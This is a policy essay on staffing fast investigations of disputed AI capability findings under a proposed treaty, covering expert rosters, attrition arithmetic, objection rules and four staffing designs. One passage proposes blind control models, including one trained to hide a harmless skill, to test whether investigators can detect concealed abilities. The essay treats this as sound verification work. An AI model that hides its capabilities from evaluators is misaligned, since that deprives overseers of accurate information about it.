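Suppose two of the three experts conclude that the model has passed the trigger, while the third thinks it helps only people with laboratory training. They could easily disagree in good faith. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how inspectors under a 1987 missile treaty used neutron measurements to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical. No comparable instrument exists for AI. Methods for examining a model's internals to explain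 its behaviour do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

If each of the three experts could report only "passed" or "not passed", and only one reported "not passed", the council could not tell whether that expert had found a flaw in the tests or was following orders from their government. The experts should therefore write down their reasons, even if the council can read them only in a secure room at the site.

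The treaty also needs a rule for split findings, written before anyone knows whose company it will hurt. Under the MIRI draft, the treaty body could order a pause in training if monitoring revealed worrying abilities, but any council member could veto its decisions. A temporary halt that began with the allegation and expired after, say, 30 days would remove some of the pressure, because the model would no longer keep improving during a slow investigation. But a government could also use a false accusation to freeze a competitor's work for a month, so the treaty would need a penalty for that.

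### How 200 experts become three

The shares in this table are assumptions, chosen to show how quickly a long list shrinks.

| Condition | Assumed share | Experts left |
|---|---|---|
| On the roster | | 200 |
| Answers within a day | 60% | 120 |
| Employer releases them in time | 50% | 60 |
| Acceptable nationality | 70% | 42 |
| No conflict of interest | 80% | 34 |
| Right specialism | 25% | 8 |
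| Already cleared | 40% | 3 |

The first share is probably too high, since only slightly more than half of the qualified experts on the UN Secretary-General's roster had any contact with UNODA in almost three years.

Multiplying the shares gives each expert a 1.7 per cent chance of being usable, or an average of 3.4 usable people from a roster of 200. If the experts' chances were independent, about one call in three would produce two people or fewer. A roster would need about 480 names to produce a team of eight on average, and it is doubtful that governments could find that many people worth listing.

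Clearing everyone in advance would help much more than adding names, leaving eight people instead of three. If employers had also signed agreements that raised the release rate from 50 to 90 per cent, 15 would remain. Without either change, persuading 90 per cent of experts to answer the phone would leave only five.

The calculation treats the conditions as independent, but they would not be, because the best specialists are likely to come from the countries and companies involved in the dispute. If only 40 per cent of the 50 people with the right specialism had an acceptable nationality, and only half of those had no conflict of interest, the final team would have one member.

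Correlation can also help, because cleared experts may mostly be government employees whose ministries want them to go. If 80 per cent of the 80 cleared experts answered and 80 per cent of those got leave, seven would remain, even if the averages for the whole roster stayed the same. But a team of seven government employees would look less independent than a mixed team of three.

Experts from the same country also tend to become unavailable together. A government that had nominated 40 people might decide that the case was too sensitive and release none of them. The treaty body should therefore limit how many experts one country can nominate, and plan for the investigation where the fewest are available as well as for the average one.

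### Which roster rules carry over

An agreed list would be as useful for AI as it is for nuclear inspections. The MIRI draft requires the accused government's consent to the team, but its article on inspections sets no deadline for objections. The government could therefore reject names one by one while the company removed evidence. The test-ban treaty avoids this by making states object in advance, and an AI treaty could copy that rule. It should also cap the number of objections, as the OSCE does, because there are so few good testers that a government could otherwise reject them all.

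A host that must admit a team within 24 hours should issue visas when it accepts the list. Some of the testing might not need visas, because the company could give the team remote access to its model on the first day. Remote tests cannot show that the company has connected the right model, but the team could use them to decide what to look for when it arrives.

Core teams that have already trained together may matter even more for AI than for chemical weapons, because a model's scores depend on how the testers run the tests. A team that waits until it is at the accused company's offices to discuss its methods will lose days and give the company a chance to argue for whichever method produces the lowest score.

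Chemical investigators use blind control samples, and a similar method could be a good way to test the AI team. The treaty body could give the team three models under code names: the suspect, an older model that everyone agrees is below the trigger, and one that engineers have trained to hide a particular skill. If the team reported that the older model had crossed the trigger, its standards would be too loose. If it missed the hidden skill, a finding that the suspect was harmless would deserve little weight.

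The controls would need care, because experienced testers might recognise a model from its writing style. The hidden skill should also be harmless, since nobody should build a second dangerous model to check the first. But the method would help with the difficulty of showing that an ability is absent, which Harack and colleagues also stress, because the team could at least say how good it was at finding hidden abilities.

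### What does not carry over

Many governments employ people who can identify a nerve agent, but far fewer employ anyone who has tested an unreleased frontier model. MIRI's team estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. It also quotes the head of an Amazon research laboratory, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge amount of computing. The pool for investigations is larger than 150 because testers don't need to be able to build a frontier model, but much of that pool works for the companies that investigators might have to examine.

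The overlap extends to government institutes. The newsletter writer tomsmilton says in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that Britain's AISI recruited technical staff from American developers, effectively for a temporary stint in government. This is a sensible way to get expertise quickly, but a Chinese developer would not regard the team as neutral.

The evidence in an AI case can also be dangerous. The most convincing proof that a model can guide a beginner to a biological weapon is a record of it doing so, and that record contains the instructions. The techniques that drew out the ability could be dangerous too, because others might use them on similar models. The public would have to accept a finding without seeing the best evidence for it, so trust in the experts would matter a great deal.

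Investigators of AI capabilities also have less to measure than nuclear inspectors. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that international nuclear inspection works because inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of fissile material, and that AI capabilities have no equivalent. Proposals that copy the nuclear agency without solving this measurement problem would create a similar institution that lacks the evidence needed to be credible. The objection is weaker if the trigger is a numerical limit on an agreed test. Even then, Baker and colleagues note that verifying a score is separate from showing that the limit addresses the danger.

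Finally, the experts' skills would quickly become outdated. If the length of task that the best models can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about tenfold in a year. An expert who took an annual refresher course, as the test-ban inspectors do, could face a model that handles tasks about ten times as long as any model covered in the last course could. Quarterly courses would limit the increase in task length to about 80 per cent, but few employers would release someone four times a year to train for an emergency that might never happen.

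A roster would therefore work only for people whose ordinary jobs keep them up to date, which again means staff of AI companies, government institutes and a few non-profit organisations. A professor who was an excellent choice at the start of a five-year listing might be of little use by the second year. Skills such as interviewing witnesses, securing computers and understanding how pathogens grow would last longer. The treaty body could list people with those skills for several years and renew the listings of model testers every few months.

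### Four ways to staff the investigation

The table compares four designs on the five tests of a fast investigation. The judgements are rough because nobody has tried any of these designs on a disputed AI finding.

| | Pure roster | Small staff with a roster | Network of national institutes | Independent experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Several days to find a team | Core team ready within hours | Fast if an institute is free | Slow to gather evidence, quick to review it |
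| Competence | Uneven and soon out of date | Good if staff test models all year | Probably the best today | Broad, but often without experience of unreleased models |
| Independence | Experts depend on employers at home | Strong, because the body pays the core team | Weak, because institutes serve governments | Strong on paper, though some rely on company money or access |
| Acceptance by the accused | Good if states objected in advance | Good if the major powers helped set it up | Poor between rivals | Uncertain |
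| Protection of secrets | Many people to clear, who return to other employers | Fewer people and common rules | Good at home, poor when a rival's institute visits | Difficult, because few have clearance |

The great advantage of a pure roster is that governments could set it up soon. MIRI's draft outlines one possible path to its treaty that begins with confidence-building measures, and a shared roster would suit that stage. American and Chinese specialists could train together on harmless models and agree on methods long before their governments agreed on what would trigger an investigation. For an actual investigation, though, getting only three people after three days from a roster of 200 is a poor result.

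The usual argument for a roster over a permanent staff is much weaker for AI than for nuclear tests or biological attacks, where investigations are rare and full-time inspectors would sit idle. Developers release new AI models constantly, and a treaty with a capability trigger would need someone to test them even if nobody had made an accusation. The MIRI draft already gives such reviews to the treaty body's officials. A small permanent staff would therefore have routine work to keep its skills fresh, which is the main thing a roster cannot provide.

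If the body employed 15 people and 70 per cent were again of acceptable nationality, ten could start within hours, all cleared and used to working together. The roster would then have to supply only the experts they lacked, such as a virologist or someone who read the company's language. The investigation could begin even if one of those experts was unavailable. If the body paid well enough, permanent staff could also accept rules about later employment that a borrowed expert would refuse.

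Recruitment would be the hard part. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reports that the independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for AI models doubted that the EU had the resources to enforce its rules. A new international body would compete for the same people with less money and probably less prestige. It would also need the United States and China to pay for an office that might one day accuse one of their companies. Both problems are manageable, though not easy, because the office would need only fifteen people.

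National institutes are the fastest option today because they already have teams, secure computers and working relationships with developers. If an allegation arrived next week, any competent investigation would probably have to borrow their staff. But they belong to governments, and it is hard to imagine China admitting an American institute to a Chinese laboratory, or the United States allowing the reverse.

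The institutes might be more acceptable in the role laboratories play in chemical investigations. An international team would control access to the model and send identical blind tasks to two institutes from opposing camps, which would run them through a secure connection. If both reported that the model had passed, neither government could easily dismiss the result. If they disagreed, a third institute could repeat the work. This would use the institutes' skills without requiring anyone to trust their motives, but it would need the kind of neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues describe. They estimate that such systems need at least a year of serious preparation, and perhaps several.

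Independent experts serving in a personal capacity would convince the public most. The UN's AI panel had many candidates, so plenty of people are willing to serve without a government's nomination. Such experts can also criticise their own country's companies, which a ministry's employee may hesitate to do. However, they would be slow to gather evidence, because most lack security clearance and experience working inside a developer's secure systems.

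Experts from a state-nominated roster would be better suited to judging evidence that others had collected. A small panel could read the investigating team's report in a secure room, question its members and publish an opinion on whether the evidence supported the finding. Like the WHO's committees, the panel would leave the decision to someone else. This would add a few days, but it would give outsiders a reason to believe a finding whose best evidence they could never see.

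Governments may not want the most independent design. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) suggests that an AI agreement could give permanent seats or extra decision-making power to the countries that lead in AI. The United States and China might not join without some such concession. But it would give the two governments most likely to face an accusation the most influence over who investigates, and a good roster or staff could do little to reduce that influence.
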